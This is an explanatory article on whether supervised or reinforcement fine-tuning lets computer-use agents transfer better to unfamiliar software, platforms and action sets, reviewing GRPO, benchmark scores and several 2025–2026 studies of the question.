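# Supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning for computer-use agents: which transfers better to new interfaces

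## How screen agents are trained and what counts as a new interface

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen and then clicking, typing, scrolling or tapping. Some can also run commands or call tools. The user gives an instruction in plain language, such as "find last month's invoice and email it to the accountant", and the agent works through it in a browser, on a desktop or on a phone.

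Developers usually build a screen agent by further training a vision-language model, a general model that accepts images as well as text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate recorded demonstrations by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model attempts tasks itself, and training weights each attempt by a reward. Developers can't record demonstrations or build practice environments for every program, and programs change their layouts, so it matters a lot which method works better on applications, websites and platforms that were left out of training.

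In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues report that early research mostly used reinforcement learning, while later work turned to large pretrained models and increasingly used imitation. They classified 87 agents and listed insufficient generalisation first among the research gaps. The survey covers work only up to 2024. Since then, reinforcement learning has come back, usually as a second stage after imitation.

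### One step of the loop

At each step $t$, an agent has the instruction $x$, the current screenshot $o_t$ and a history $h_t$, typically a window of its own recent responses. It uses these to write a response $y_t$, which consists of some reasoning $r_t$ and an action $a_t$. The harness, the program around the model, executes the action and captures the next screenshot, $o_{t+1}$. This loop repeats until the agent declares the task finished or runs out of steps. The full record of one attempt is called a trajectory. This notation comes from *UI-Mate* (2026), a technical report by Tencent's Hy Frontier Team on an agent whose weights anyone can download.

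Suppose an agent is told to save an open document. It might reason that "the disk icon in the toolbar saves the file" and then click at position (412, 58). Grounding means turning "the disk icon" into those coordinates, and an agent can fail at it even when its plan is right.

Screenshots can also omit information, such as whether a document has been saved to disk, so the trajectory alone isn't enough to determine whether an attempt succeeded. A script or a second model, called a verifier, decides this by inspecting the outcome, often checking files and application settings directly.

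### What a demonstration teaches

SFT takes one step from a demonstration, gives the model the same instruction, history and screenshot, and trains it to reproduce the teacher's response one token (a word fragment) at a time:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_t|}\sum_{k=1}^{|y_t|} \log \pi_\theta\left(y_{t,k} \mid y_{t,<k},\, x, h_t, o_t\right)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_{t,k}$ is the $k$-th token of the teacher's response and $|y_t|$ is the response's length. The loss measures how unlikely the teacher's responses are under the model, on average. The formula doesn't include task success, which affects training only through the choice of which demonstrations to keep.

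In the earlier document example, suppose there is a single demonstration, in which the teacher clicks the disk icon. If the whole action is treated as one token and the model initially gives it a probability of 20%, the loss is $-\ln 0.2$, about 1.61. Training that raises the probability to 60% lowers the loss to about 0.51. Because probabilities sum to one, the combined probability of all other actions falls from 80% to 40%. Those actions include pressing Ctrl+S, which would have saved the file just as well.

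Whether the model learns "click the disk icon" or "click at (412, 58)" depends on the other demonstrations. Both rules give the same loss if every demonstration has the same screen layout, but only a rule that looks for the icon keeps the loss low across thousands of layouts. This is one reason to be cautious about the popular claim that imitation memorises.

### What a reward teaches

The most common reinforcement algorithm in this field is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task $G$ times, the verifier gives each attempt a reward $R_i$, and the algorithm scores each attempt against its siblings. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, give the score, or advantage, as

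$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s_R}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s_R$ is their standard deviation. Training then maximises the group's average of the following term, written here for attempts of a single response:

$$J_i(\theta) = \begin{cases} A_i \min(\rho_i,\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } A_i \ge 0 \\ A_i \max(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } A_i < 0 \end{cases} \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, h, o)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x, h, o)}$$

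The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability of response $y_i$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. Training raises the ratio when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The clip, which is the cut-off at $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$, removes any further benefit once the ratio moves more than a small amount $\epsilon$ from 1, which limits how far a single batch can move the model. Some versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a reference model.

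If the agent tries to save the document four times and succeeds twice, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | Reward | Weight in rejection fine-tuning | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the disk icon | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Clicks the printer icon beside it | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Opens the File menu, then declares the task finished | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Presses Ctrl+S | 1 | 1 | +1 |

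GRPO makes both working routes more likely and both mistakes less likely. Training on the single demonstration makes only one route more likely and doesn't specifically target the mistakes.

The third column shows rejection fine-tuning, which falls between the other two methods. The model makes its own attempts, a filter discards the failures, and ordinary SFT runs on the rest. (The abbreviation RFT is used for both this and reinforcement fine-tuning, which causes confusion.) The methods are more closely related than their formulas suggest, because at the first update every $\rho_i$ equals 1 and GRPO's gradient is the imitation gradient multiplied by an advantage. They differ in whose attempts the model trains on and in whether failures are ignored or penalized.

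If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so the update makes no attempt more or less likely. The same happens if all four succeed. UI-Mate discards such groups during training. The lack of signal from failed groups is a serious limit for unfamiliar software. An agent that succeeds 2% of the time in a new program will fail every attempt in about 72% of groups of sixteen, and it learns nothing from those groups. It would learn something immediately from one good demonstration of the same task, which is the usual argument for a warm start, a round of SFT before reinforcement begins.

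Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies rare successes. If one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +3.9 and each failure gets −0.26, so a lucky attempt or a verifier's mistake has a large effect on the update.

### Small errors over long tasks

Because of compounding error, an agent that chooses correctly 95% of the time finishes about 36% of 20-step tasks ($0.95^{20}$), if every step must be right and errors are independent.

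Agents can recover from a bad click, but the click also changes the screen. The agent then has to continue from a page its training may never have covered, which makes another error more likely. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), by Xiaomi's SeerRay Team, describes this problem and attributes it partly to the usual demonstration data, which shows correct actions on correct screens but little about how to notice a mistake and recover from it. Reinforcement fine-tuning has an advantage here because the model trains on the screens its own mistakes lead to.

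SFT can also use demonstrations that start from the agent's own mistakes. Xiaomi's team produced these in two ways. Annotators replayed failed attempts, found the first important error and wrote in the right action. A teacher model also scored the agent as it worked and took over for a few steps after a run of low scores. So when an experiment finds that reinforcement fine-tuning recovers from mistakes better, some of the difference may come from which screens were in the training data.

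### Five levels of novelty

"New interface" covers several quite different situations. Suppose a team has trained an agent on one word processor on a Linux desktop.

1. A new task in a known app: the agent has practised saving and now has to add a table of contents.
2. A different app with the same function: another word processor, with other menus and icons.
3. A new category of app: a video editor.
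4. A new platform: a phone, or Windows.
5. A new set of observations or actions: the page's underlying code in place of a screenshot, or a command line added to the mouse and keyboard.

Published tests tend to cover one or two of these. *CoAdapt-GUI* (2026) mentions earlier studies that held out websites, tasks, applications or whole categories of application. It also mentions a phone benchmark, AndroidWorld-Generalization, that separates unseen instances of a task, unseen task templates and unseen apps. An unseen instance (the same task with a different name or date filled in) is easier than anything on the list above, and a paper that reports "generalisation" may have tested only unseen instances.

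The order is only a rough guide to difficulty, and the levels overlap. Moving to a phone replaces clicks with taps and swipes, so level 4 nearly always involves some of level 5. Platform is still a separate level because habits that suit one platform can be wrong on another. *UI-MOPD* (2026) warns that mixing desktop and phone training directly may blur the patterns specific to each. At level 5, Sager and colleagues expect agents that work from images to generalise better than agents that read page code, because the code is inconsistent across sites.

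"New" also has to mean not used in fine-tuning, because the starting model was probably trained earlier on screenshots and help pages of popular programs, and outsiders mostly can't check whether it was.

### Score and drop

Researchers commonly measure how well an agent transfers by its score on new software or by the drop in its score from familiar to new software. These measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose agent A completes 80% of tasks in familiar apps and 60% in new ones, while agent B completes 50% and 45%. B has the smaller drop, at 5 percentage points compared with 20, but a user with a new app should choose A because it completes more tasks in new apps.

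*Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses a careful version of the second measure. It tests phone agents on the same task in a standard benchmark's app and in other apps of the same category, across 52 apps in all. It averages success rates over tasks and runs within each app, then weights the apps equally so that an app with many tasks doesn't dominate the result. The final figure is the success rate on the alternative apps minus the rate on the standard ones, so a negative number means the agent did worse on the alternatives.

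The drop in an agent's score between familiar apps and new ones is easy to misread. An agent that fails on both has a drop of zero. The new apps may also be harder, in which case every agent's score drops and the training method has little to do with it. The best remedy is to run the starting model, before fine-tuning, on the same new apps and measure how much each method adds to its score. Some experiments omit this baseline, which makes their results much harder to interpret.

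### The benchmarks and where scores stand

Six benchmarks keep coming up.

- OSWorld-Verified is a corrected version of OSWorld, with tasks in real Linux desktop programs and scripts that check the result.
- WindowsAgentArena does much the same for Windows.
- AndroidWorld has tasks in phone apps on an emulator, with programmatic checks.
- WebArena uses working copies of typical websites, such as a shop and a forum, which researchers host themselves.
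- WebVoyager sets tasks on live public websites.
- Online-Mind2Web also uses live websites, and a wider range of them.

Scores on OSWorld-Verified have risen very fast. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results as of 7 August, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% and Claude Opus 5 at 83.4%, both working from the screen alone. An agent framework that can also write code leads the full board at 90.2%. In July 2025, the best single model working from the screen alone, without an agent framework, scored 43.9%. The laboratories' own figures, which R&D World (2026) collected, are close to the official ones, at 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

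The best agents may have little room left to improve on existing benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Qian, 2026) audited 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, because the checker rejected a valid result or the task was broken. If that rate held for OSWorld-Verified, Fable 5's score would rise by about two points. Finer grading, however, lowers scores. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) scored agents on more than 2,800 subgoals, and Opus 5 got 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

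The leading laboratories now also report results on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with tasks that can take about an hour. OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9%. The two scores aren't directly comparable because Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for its run. Both scores include credit for partly finished tasks. Fable 5.1 scores 41.7% when only fully completed tasks count.

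GPT-5.5 scores highest in UI-Mate's comparison on WindowsAgentArena, at 70.4%, and Xiaomi's agent scores highest in its own team's comparison on AndroidWorld, at 78.9%. *Computer use is far from solved* (Steelman Labs, 2026) reports that prototype web agents from 2024 and 2025 scored between 60.76% and 97.4% across OSWorld, WebArena, AndroidWorld and WebVoyager. The company attributes these high scores to the tests' mostly static environments, clean text versions of the page and small set of actions. If that's right, a high score on these tests is weak evidence about performance at level 5.

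These frontier scores can't settle whether supervised or reinforcement fine-tuning transfers better to new interfaces, because each score reflects the combined effect of a system's pretraining, fine-tuning and harness.

### Two current recipes

Most developers who publish their recipes now use both supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. Tencent's team, for example, started from Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and first fine-tuned it on agent trajectories and human recordings. They kept a trajectory only if a check found evidence for every required result, and they used a teacher model to add reasoning to the recordings. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning in live environments, with a verifier for each task.

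UI-Mate changes the standard GRPO baseline by weighting the average reward by the number of steps in each attempt. Failed attempts tend to be longer, and every step inherits its attempt's advantage, so without the weighting, failures would influence the update more than successes. In the save example, if the two successes took one step each and the two failures took three each, the baseline would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. Each step in a successful attempt would then get an advantage of +0.75 and each step in a failed one −0.25, making the positive and negative totals equal in size. UI-Mate also omits the division by the standard deviation, to avoid inflating advantages in groups where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail.

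The team had a language model audit verifier scripts that had already passed an automatic consistency test. About 18% still didn't match their instructions, most often because they were too strict. A wrong verifier does more harm in training than in a benchmark, since the agent learns from it.

Xiaomi's team used three stages on Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, another Alibaba model:

| Stage | Material | What the model learns from |
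|---|---|---|
| SFT | About 1.2 million steps from 120,000 trajectories, plus 4.4 million grounding examples | The recorded response |
| Step-level reinforcement | About 400,000 steps from 40,000 trajectories | A reward for each single response, with no live app |
| Agentic reinforcement | Several thousand tasks, attempted live | A reward for the whole attempt |

The middle stage combines reinforcement learning with demonstrations, since its reward depends partly on whether the agent's action matches the recorded one. "Used RL" in a paper could refer to this stage or to the live version, and there's no reason to assume the two transfer equally well.

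Both teams say that SFT teaches the model the response format, grounding and ordinary workflows, while live reinforcement learning adds long-range planning and recovery from errors. That is plausible, but their headline results don't test it. UI-Mate's tables compare the starting model with the finished one, showing a rise from 52.5% to 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified and from 47.1% to 66.2% on WindowsAgentArena. They don't show how much of either gain came from SFT and how much from reinforcement learning. It is also unclear whether Windows is a new platform for this agent. The team presents WindowsAgentArena as a test of generalisation across platforms, but the system that collected the agent's training attempts also ran on Windows.

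Xiaomi's results have a similar problem, on a larger scale. The team built RealMobile, a set of 100 tasks in 14 popular commercial apps on physical phones. UI-Venus-1.5-30B-A3B, a rival agent whose training included live reinforcement, scores 77.6% on AndroidWorld and 21.0% on RealMobile. Xiaomi's agent scores 78.9% and 72.0%. The 51-point difference on RealMobile may not come from the training recipe, because Xiaomi's agent had probably already trained on most of the test apps. Xiaomi collected its phone data on the 100 most-used commercial apps, which very likely include most of the 14.

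## The 2025 experiment behind "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

Much of the belief that reinforcement fine-tuning transfers better than SFT comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. The paper uses a card game and street navigation rather than software tasks, but it starts both methods from the same checkpoint and gives them equal computation. This makes its comparison far cleaner than any in the Tencent and Xiaomi reports. One of its tests also closely resembles changing an agent's controls.

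### A card game and a walk through New York

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model gets four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each card's number exactly once and equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all count as 10. In the test, they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand includes at least one of them. The prompt states the current rule in both training and testing. A second version shows pictures of the cards, which let the researchers train on black suits and test on red ones.

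In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows written directions along real streets and picks one action at each point. During training, it turns by choosing one of eight compass headings. In the test, it chooses left, right, slightly left or slightly right instead, while the actions for moving forward and stopping stay the same. This task also has a text version and a version with street photographs. For a visual test, the team trained the model on New York routes and tested it on 18 routes across nine cities.

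In this experiment, swapping the turning commands comes closest to a new interface. The streets and the right route stay the same, but the model has to issue commands it never practised, like an agent whose harness offers taps instead of clicks. This is level 5 on the earlier scale of novelty, a new set of actions. It's a mild case, because the prompt lists the new commands and the written directions often already contain the answer. For example, "turn right to face north" works with either set of commands.

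Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model from Meta, a first round of SFT. One copy then continued with SFT on expert answers, while the other switched to Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm GRPO derives from. PPO uses a second network to score each attempt, whereas GRPO compares it with other attempts at the same task.

In the card game, the model earned 5 points for a correct equation. It lost 1 point for a legal equation that didn't equal 24, 2 for one that used the wrong numbers and 3 for any other illegal answer. It could try up to five times per hand, and the verifier returned a message after each failure. In navigation, the model earned 1 point for every correct action and lost 1 for every wrong one. The navigation reward is therefore closer to the one in Xiaomi's step-level stage than to a reward for finishing a task.

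### The scores

| Test | What changed | Shared starting checkpoint | More SFT | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, pictures | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Turning commands | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, photographs | Turning commands | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, pictures | Red suits | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
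| Navigation, photographs | Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The two rows with new turning commands count single steps, and the others count whole hands or routes. In-domain results, which the paper plots as curves, are quite different because SFT also learned the training rules well. The exception was the card game with pictures, where no SFT run exceeded about 30% even after a search over learning rates.

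In the tests with changed rules, most of the gap between reinforcement learning and SFT comes from SFT making the model worse. On the text task with new turning commands, the starting checkpoint already chose the right action 80.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised that by 11 points, while further SFT lowered it by nearly 80. In one published example, the model trained with SFT had only left and right to choose from but answered "northwest".

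The 1.3% probably overstates the damage. An episode ends after a second wrong answer at the same point, and the printed routes begin with a turn, so a model that can't name a turn never reaches the forward steps it could still get right.

Reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points on the new card values, and the gain depended on how many tries the model had at each hand. Chu and colleagues measured a gain of 0.48 points with one try and 5.99 with ten. The prompt they print for this test also contradicts itself. The task description gives the new values, but the line on output format gives face cards a value of 10. If the test used that wording, a model that kept to the old rule was following one of two conflicting instructions.

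Reinforcement did much better than SFT on the visual tests. The percentages for other cities correspond to 3 of 18 routes completed at the start, 14 after reinforcement and 2 after more SFT. The gain of 11 routes is unlikely to be due to chance, but SFT's decline of one route could be. With photographs and new turning commands together, neither method completed more than 1% of routes. We would expect this if errors compound, since an agent that gets 45% of steps right would finish a ten-step route about once in 3,000 attempts.

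### Why SFT still had to come first

The team also tried reinforcement on the text card game without SFT first, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, unstructured replies, in one case starting a Python program to search for the answer, so the verifier had no equation to reward. SFT taught the model the answer format, so reinforcement could then improve its answers. Chu and colleagues note that the need for SFT depends on the base model, since DeepSeek had reported success without it on a different one.

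After too much SFT, RL also couldn't restore the lost ability when it started from a checkpoint that got fewer than 1% of steps right with the new turning commands.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reran the card and navigation tasks and tested many checkpoints to see what happens between those extremes. Accuracy on the new card values peaked early in SFT, at checkpoint 140 for the Llama model, and then fell while in-domain accuracy kept rising. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the loss but rarely beat the early peak, and it helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1200. In that range the model solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems, so its attempts included a useful mix of successes and failures.

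This evidence suggests that the original study compared RL with an SFT model trained well past its best. Developers might not be able to avoid the same problem, because the loss on held-out hands under the training rule didn't show when performance under the new rule began to fall. Finding the peak takes test data with the new rule, and nobody has the equivalent for an application they haven't seen. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports the opposite curve for training on long reasoning demonstrations, with performance outside the training domain first dipping and later rising above the base model's. Since performance can move in either direction as training continues, a comparison at a single checkpoint can mislead.

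### Renaming the actions during training

Chu and colleagues tested whether their demonstrations caused the failure by repeating SFT on the card game with records that included mistakes and the verifier's messages. The model still failed on the new rule, and they concluded that the cause was "the fundamental nature of SFT training rather than the SFT data". But those records didn't vary the rule either. Face cards counted as 10 in every example, so a model could ignore the sentence of the prompt stating the rule and still match the training examples.

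Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested this explanation on the same card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play Sokoban with the commands up, down, left and right, then told them at test time to use numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead. Success fell to zero. The team then ran a version of the test that asked for numbers but accepted only the original words. Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles and Llama 90%, so the models could still play the game but had learned to ignore the instructions.

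Lin and colleagues kept the SFT loss the same and fixed the problem by changing the training data so that the model had to use the instructions. For each Sokoban example, they drew four random words, told the model which direction each one meant and changed the answer to match. For cards, they trained on several sets of values, such as counting all face cards as 8, or counting them as 7, 8 and 9, and excluded the values used in testing.

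They also tried demonstrations that spell out the reasoning before the answer. To get these, they trained another model, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement on each task, sampled 16 solutions per problem and kept the correct ones. The reinforcement baseline got ten steps of SFT on reasoning demonstrations and then GRPO, on fixed prompts. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Training | Sokoban, familiar commands | Sokoban, new commands (three sets) | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar values | Cards, 11, 12 and 13 |
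|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT, answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT, reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
| SFT, reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Warm start, then reinforcement | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

For new commands, the second row is one of the clearest results in this debate. A search program wrote the answers, so no reinforcement went into the data, and the loss was ordinary imitation. Varying the names still raised success from zero to between 84% and 92%, so the "nature of SFT" can't be what made the models fail with unfamiliar commands.

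The card results are more mixed. On the original test, in which face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7%. They helped more when face cards counted as 5 or 7, which kept the arithmetic within familiar numbers. Reasoning demonstrations from a model trained with reinforcement learning raised the score on the original test to 86%. The paper shows that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning found, which is useful but still requires reinforcement learning.

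Reinforcement also got a weaker trial than SFT. Lin and colleagues never ran it with varied prompts, and their Llama run reached only 43% on Sokoban with the familiar commands, so it had hardly learned the game. They picked each method's best checkpoint by its average on the tests themselves, which inflates every reported score. When both methods use reasoning and fixed prompts, the difference on new commands is modest for Qwen, with SFT scoring 22–80% and reinforcement 55–76%. With Llama, reinforcement also led on five-card hands, at 37% against 23% for the best SFT recipe.

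### Leaving out the hardest examples

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, propose a different cause. GRPO gets no signal when a model's attempts at an example all fail or all succeed, so it learns only from examples of intermediate difficulty. SFT trains on every demonstration, and those hardest for the model produce the largest updates.

To test the idea, the researchers had Qwen2.5-VL models with 3 and 7 billion parameters answer each training question eight times. They called a question easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all eight were wrong and medium otherwise. One task was naming the object in a photograph, and its out-of-domain tests used artistic renditions and deliberately tricky photographs. The other was grounding, which means drawing a box around the thing a phrase describes, and its tests used new kinds of phrases and images.

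For photographs, training the 7B model on hard examples raised in-domain accuracy by 7.1 points but lowered accuracy on artistic renditions by 14.1. Training it on an equal number of medium-difficulty examples raised in-domain accuracy by 7.3 points and accuracy on renditions by 1.4. In a separate test, a training set with 5% hard examples lowered accuracy on renditions by 3.7 points compared with a set that had none.

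Lu and colleagues then compared SFT on filtered data with GRPO on all of it. This table averages their two out-of-domain tests for each task:

| Training | Photographs, 3B | Photographs, 7B | Grounding, 3B | Grounding, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, all examples | 44.4% | 44.4% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| GRPO, all examples | 46.4% | 47.5% | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| SFT, medium only | 48.9% | 49.1% | 69.2% | 71.7% |
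| SFT, easy and medium | 49.5% | 50.2% | 69.4% | 72.0% |

Filtered SFT beat GRPO by about 3 points on photographs and took between a third and a fifth of the training time. On grounding, the part of the experiment closest to computer use, the two scored about the same, with GRPO ahead on the smaller model and slightly behind on the larger one. The paper also overstates SFT's headline lead over GRPO for the 7B model. It reports an average of 62.1% for SFT on easy and medium examples, but the four underlying scores average 61.1%, which reduces the lead from 2.6 points to 1.6.

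This kind of filter would be awkward for an agent facing unfamiliar software, because the "hard" examples are the tasks the agent always fails, and teaching those is the usual reason for collecting demonstrations. The photograph models lost little by skipping hard examples, since medium ones taught the training task just as well. But an agent that has never made a pivot table may have no medium examples of that task to learn from. GRPO also re-sorts tasks during training, so a task the agent always fails at first can become useful later, whereas Lu and colleagues sorted their examples once, before training.

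### Which explanation holds up

Neither reply separates the effect of the training objective from the effect of the data's source. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, but only with text. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks outside maths, in areas including science, planning and common sense. GRPO raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

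SFT on one correct solution per problem did worse, but the source of the solutions mattered. Solutions from the GRPO-trained model gave 38.7, and solutions from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, gave 34.9. GRPO had seen eight attempts per problem, though, so the team enlarged the SFT sets to match, at about 138,000 solutions each, wrong ones included. The results were then:

- 43.7 with solutions from the GRPO-trained model
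- 36.7 with solutions from Qwen3-14B
- 44.4 with 90% from the GRPO-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B

The best SFT results are about equal to GRPO's 43.8, given standard errors of about 0.4 and a single training run for each. Changing the source of the solutions moved the score by 7 points, with the loss and the amount of data held constant. A second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed the same pattern with a gap of 2.4 points.

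Some of this may reflect answer format more than reasoning. In the smaller experiment, the model that learned from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options, where guessing would score about 10%. It was most likely giving answers in a form the scorer couldn't read, much like the Sokoban models that kept answering "up" when the prompt called for a number. MMLU-Pro and a variant account for about 70% of GRPO's lead over that model.

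Of the three candidates, the objective is the weakest explanation, because the same imitation loss either fails completely or matches reinforcement depending on what it imitates. One argument for the objective remains open. Jin and colleagues point out that SFT penalises correct answers missing from the demonstrations, such as Ctrl+S in the save example, but nobody in this exchange isolated that effect.

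Selecting training data by difficulty explains some of the results on photographs, but nobody has tested it on the tasks that started the debate, and its advantage mostly disappears on grounding. The source and variety of the data are the best-supported explanations. More varied data eliminated the failure on renamed commands, and data from a better source closed the gap on general reasoning.

These results weaken the case for reinforcement learning less than they seem to. The best demonstrations in both Lin and colleagues and Hou and colleagues came from models trained with reinforcement learning, so a team copying their SFT results would have to run reinforcement learning first. If the available demonstrations are few and uniform, continuing to imitate them still carries the risk that Chu and colleagues found.

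### How far this is from using a computer

In the rule and command tests, the prompt describes what has changed. An agent that opens an unfamiliar spreadsheet program isn't told that "Sort" has moved to another menu and has to find it by looking and trying. Neither the card game nor the navigation task tests this kind of exploration. The results are more directly relevant to a change of harness, where the prompt does list the new actions.

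Mistakes also have few consequences. The navigation model gets a second try at the same corner, and then the episode ends, so it never has to find its way back from a wrong street. The experiment therefore doesn't test error recovery, where reinforcement fine-tuning is most likely to have an advantage. Mistakes matter more in Sokoban, where a badly pushed box can make the puzzle unsolvable, but the model has only four moves and a small grid written out in text. A desktop agent chooses among thousands of screen positions, and only the grounding test in Lu and colleagues involves a similar choice.

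The rewards are also unusually easy to compute correctly. A short program can check whether an expression equals 24, whereas many of Tencent's verifier scripts for desktop tasks turned out to be wrong.

Prompt variety would also be harder to supply. Lin and colleagues could easily invent new names for four moves. Doing the same for an office program would take thousands of working versions with different menus, icons and layouts.

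## Reward training on single actions with small datasets

Setting up and running live software for an agent to practise on is expensive. In spring 2025, several teams avoided that expense by applying reinforcement fine-tuning to recorded screenshots and scoring one action at a time. Their results gave rise to the claim that reinforcement fine-tuning transfers better than SFT for screen agents in particular.

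### Scoring an action against a recording

Each training example consists of an instruction, a screenshot and the action that a person took. The model generates several responses, a short script scores each one against the recorded action, and GRPO updates the model to make the higher-scoring responses more likely. The model's actions are never executed, so it gets no feedback on what they would have led to.

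Lu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *UI-R1*, give one point for each of three things:

1. The response has the required format, with reasoning and answer in separate tags.
2. The action type (click, scroll, type and so on) matches the recorded one.
3. For a click, the coordinates fall inside the box around the recorded target.

Suppose the task is again to save a document, and the recorded action is a click on the disk icon.

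| Response | Format | Type | In the box | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks the middle of the disk icon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| Clicks the corner of the disk icon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | +0.90 |
| Clicks the printer icon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −0.30 |
| Presses Ctrl+S | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.51 |

The second row shows an advantage over SFT, which would train the model towards one exact point and treat a click on the icon's corner as an error. The last row shows a serious flaw, because Ctrl+S saves the document but gets the lowest score of the four.

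The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) defends such rules because they take little compute, are reproducible and are easy to audit, but it concedes that they give only narrow evidence about the task.

### From phones to websites and desktops

Lu, Chai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 136 phone examples, 101 of them clicks. They kept only examples the model initially got wrong. For comparison, they ran SFT on 500 phone examples. They tested on ScreenSpot, where a model must click a described element in a screenshot, and ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses the same task with high-resolution screenshots of 23 professional applications.

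| Test | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot, web text | 60.0% | 78.3% | 85.2% |
| ScreenSpot, web icons | 43.2% | 63.1% | 73.3% |
| ScreenSpot, desktop text | 80.9% | 85.0% | 90.2% |
| ScreenSpot, desktop icons | 40.0% | 46.4% | 59.3% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 11.8% | 10.8% | 17.8% |

This comparison does test transfer to new platforms, and reinforcement fine-tuning scores higher than SFT in every row. SFT also transferred well, though less well than reinforcement. Training it on phone screenshots raised accuracy on web icons by 20 points. Lu, Chai and colleagues conclude from the last row that SFT loses much of its effect outside its training domain, but the other four rows don't support that.

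The two methods also used different training data. The SFT run used ScreenSpot's whole phone set, while the reinforcement run took its click examples from the hard part of that set. In a separate comparison, reinforcement did worse when trained on the whole set than on the selected data, so SFT's larger dataset may also have been less useful for training.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-R1*, removed this confound by giving both methods the same 3,000 examples. Half came with an instruction for the single step ("tap the search bar") and half with only the overall goal. The team also added a reward for typing the right text. These scores average accuracy on action type, grounding and the complete step:

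| Model and test | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, step instructions | 55.7% | 65.8% | 80.9% |
| 7B, step instructions | 79.1% | 80.1% | 83.3% |
| 3B, goal only | 37.3% | 41.0% | 49.8% |
| 7B, goal only | 50.5% | 51.0% | 56.1% |

Reinforcement fine-tuning again outperforms SFT, though by much less on the larger model. The team had already removed examples that a 7B model always or never got right, and SFT used this filtered data too. This suggests that difficulty selection doesn't fully explain reinforcement's lead.

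GUI-R1, however, provides weaker evidence about new interfaces than UI-R1 does. Its training examples came from Windows, Linux, macOS, Android and the web, so none of the platforms in its tests were new.

### How strong the baselines were

Luo and colleagues trained the reinforcement model for nine passes over the data but the SFT model for only one, to avoid overfitting. The 7B model barely changed after SFT, which looks more like undertraining than overfitting. They also cite a drop in grounding on one phone benchmark as a sign of SFT's limits. At 7B, SFT lowered that score from 87.1% to 85.7%, but reinforcement lowered it more, to 84.0%.

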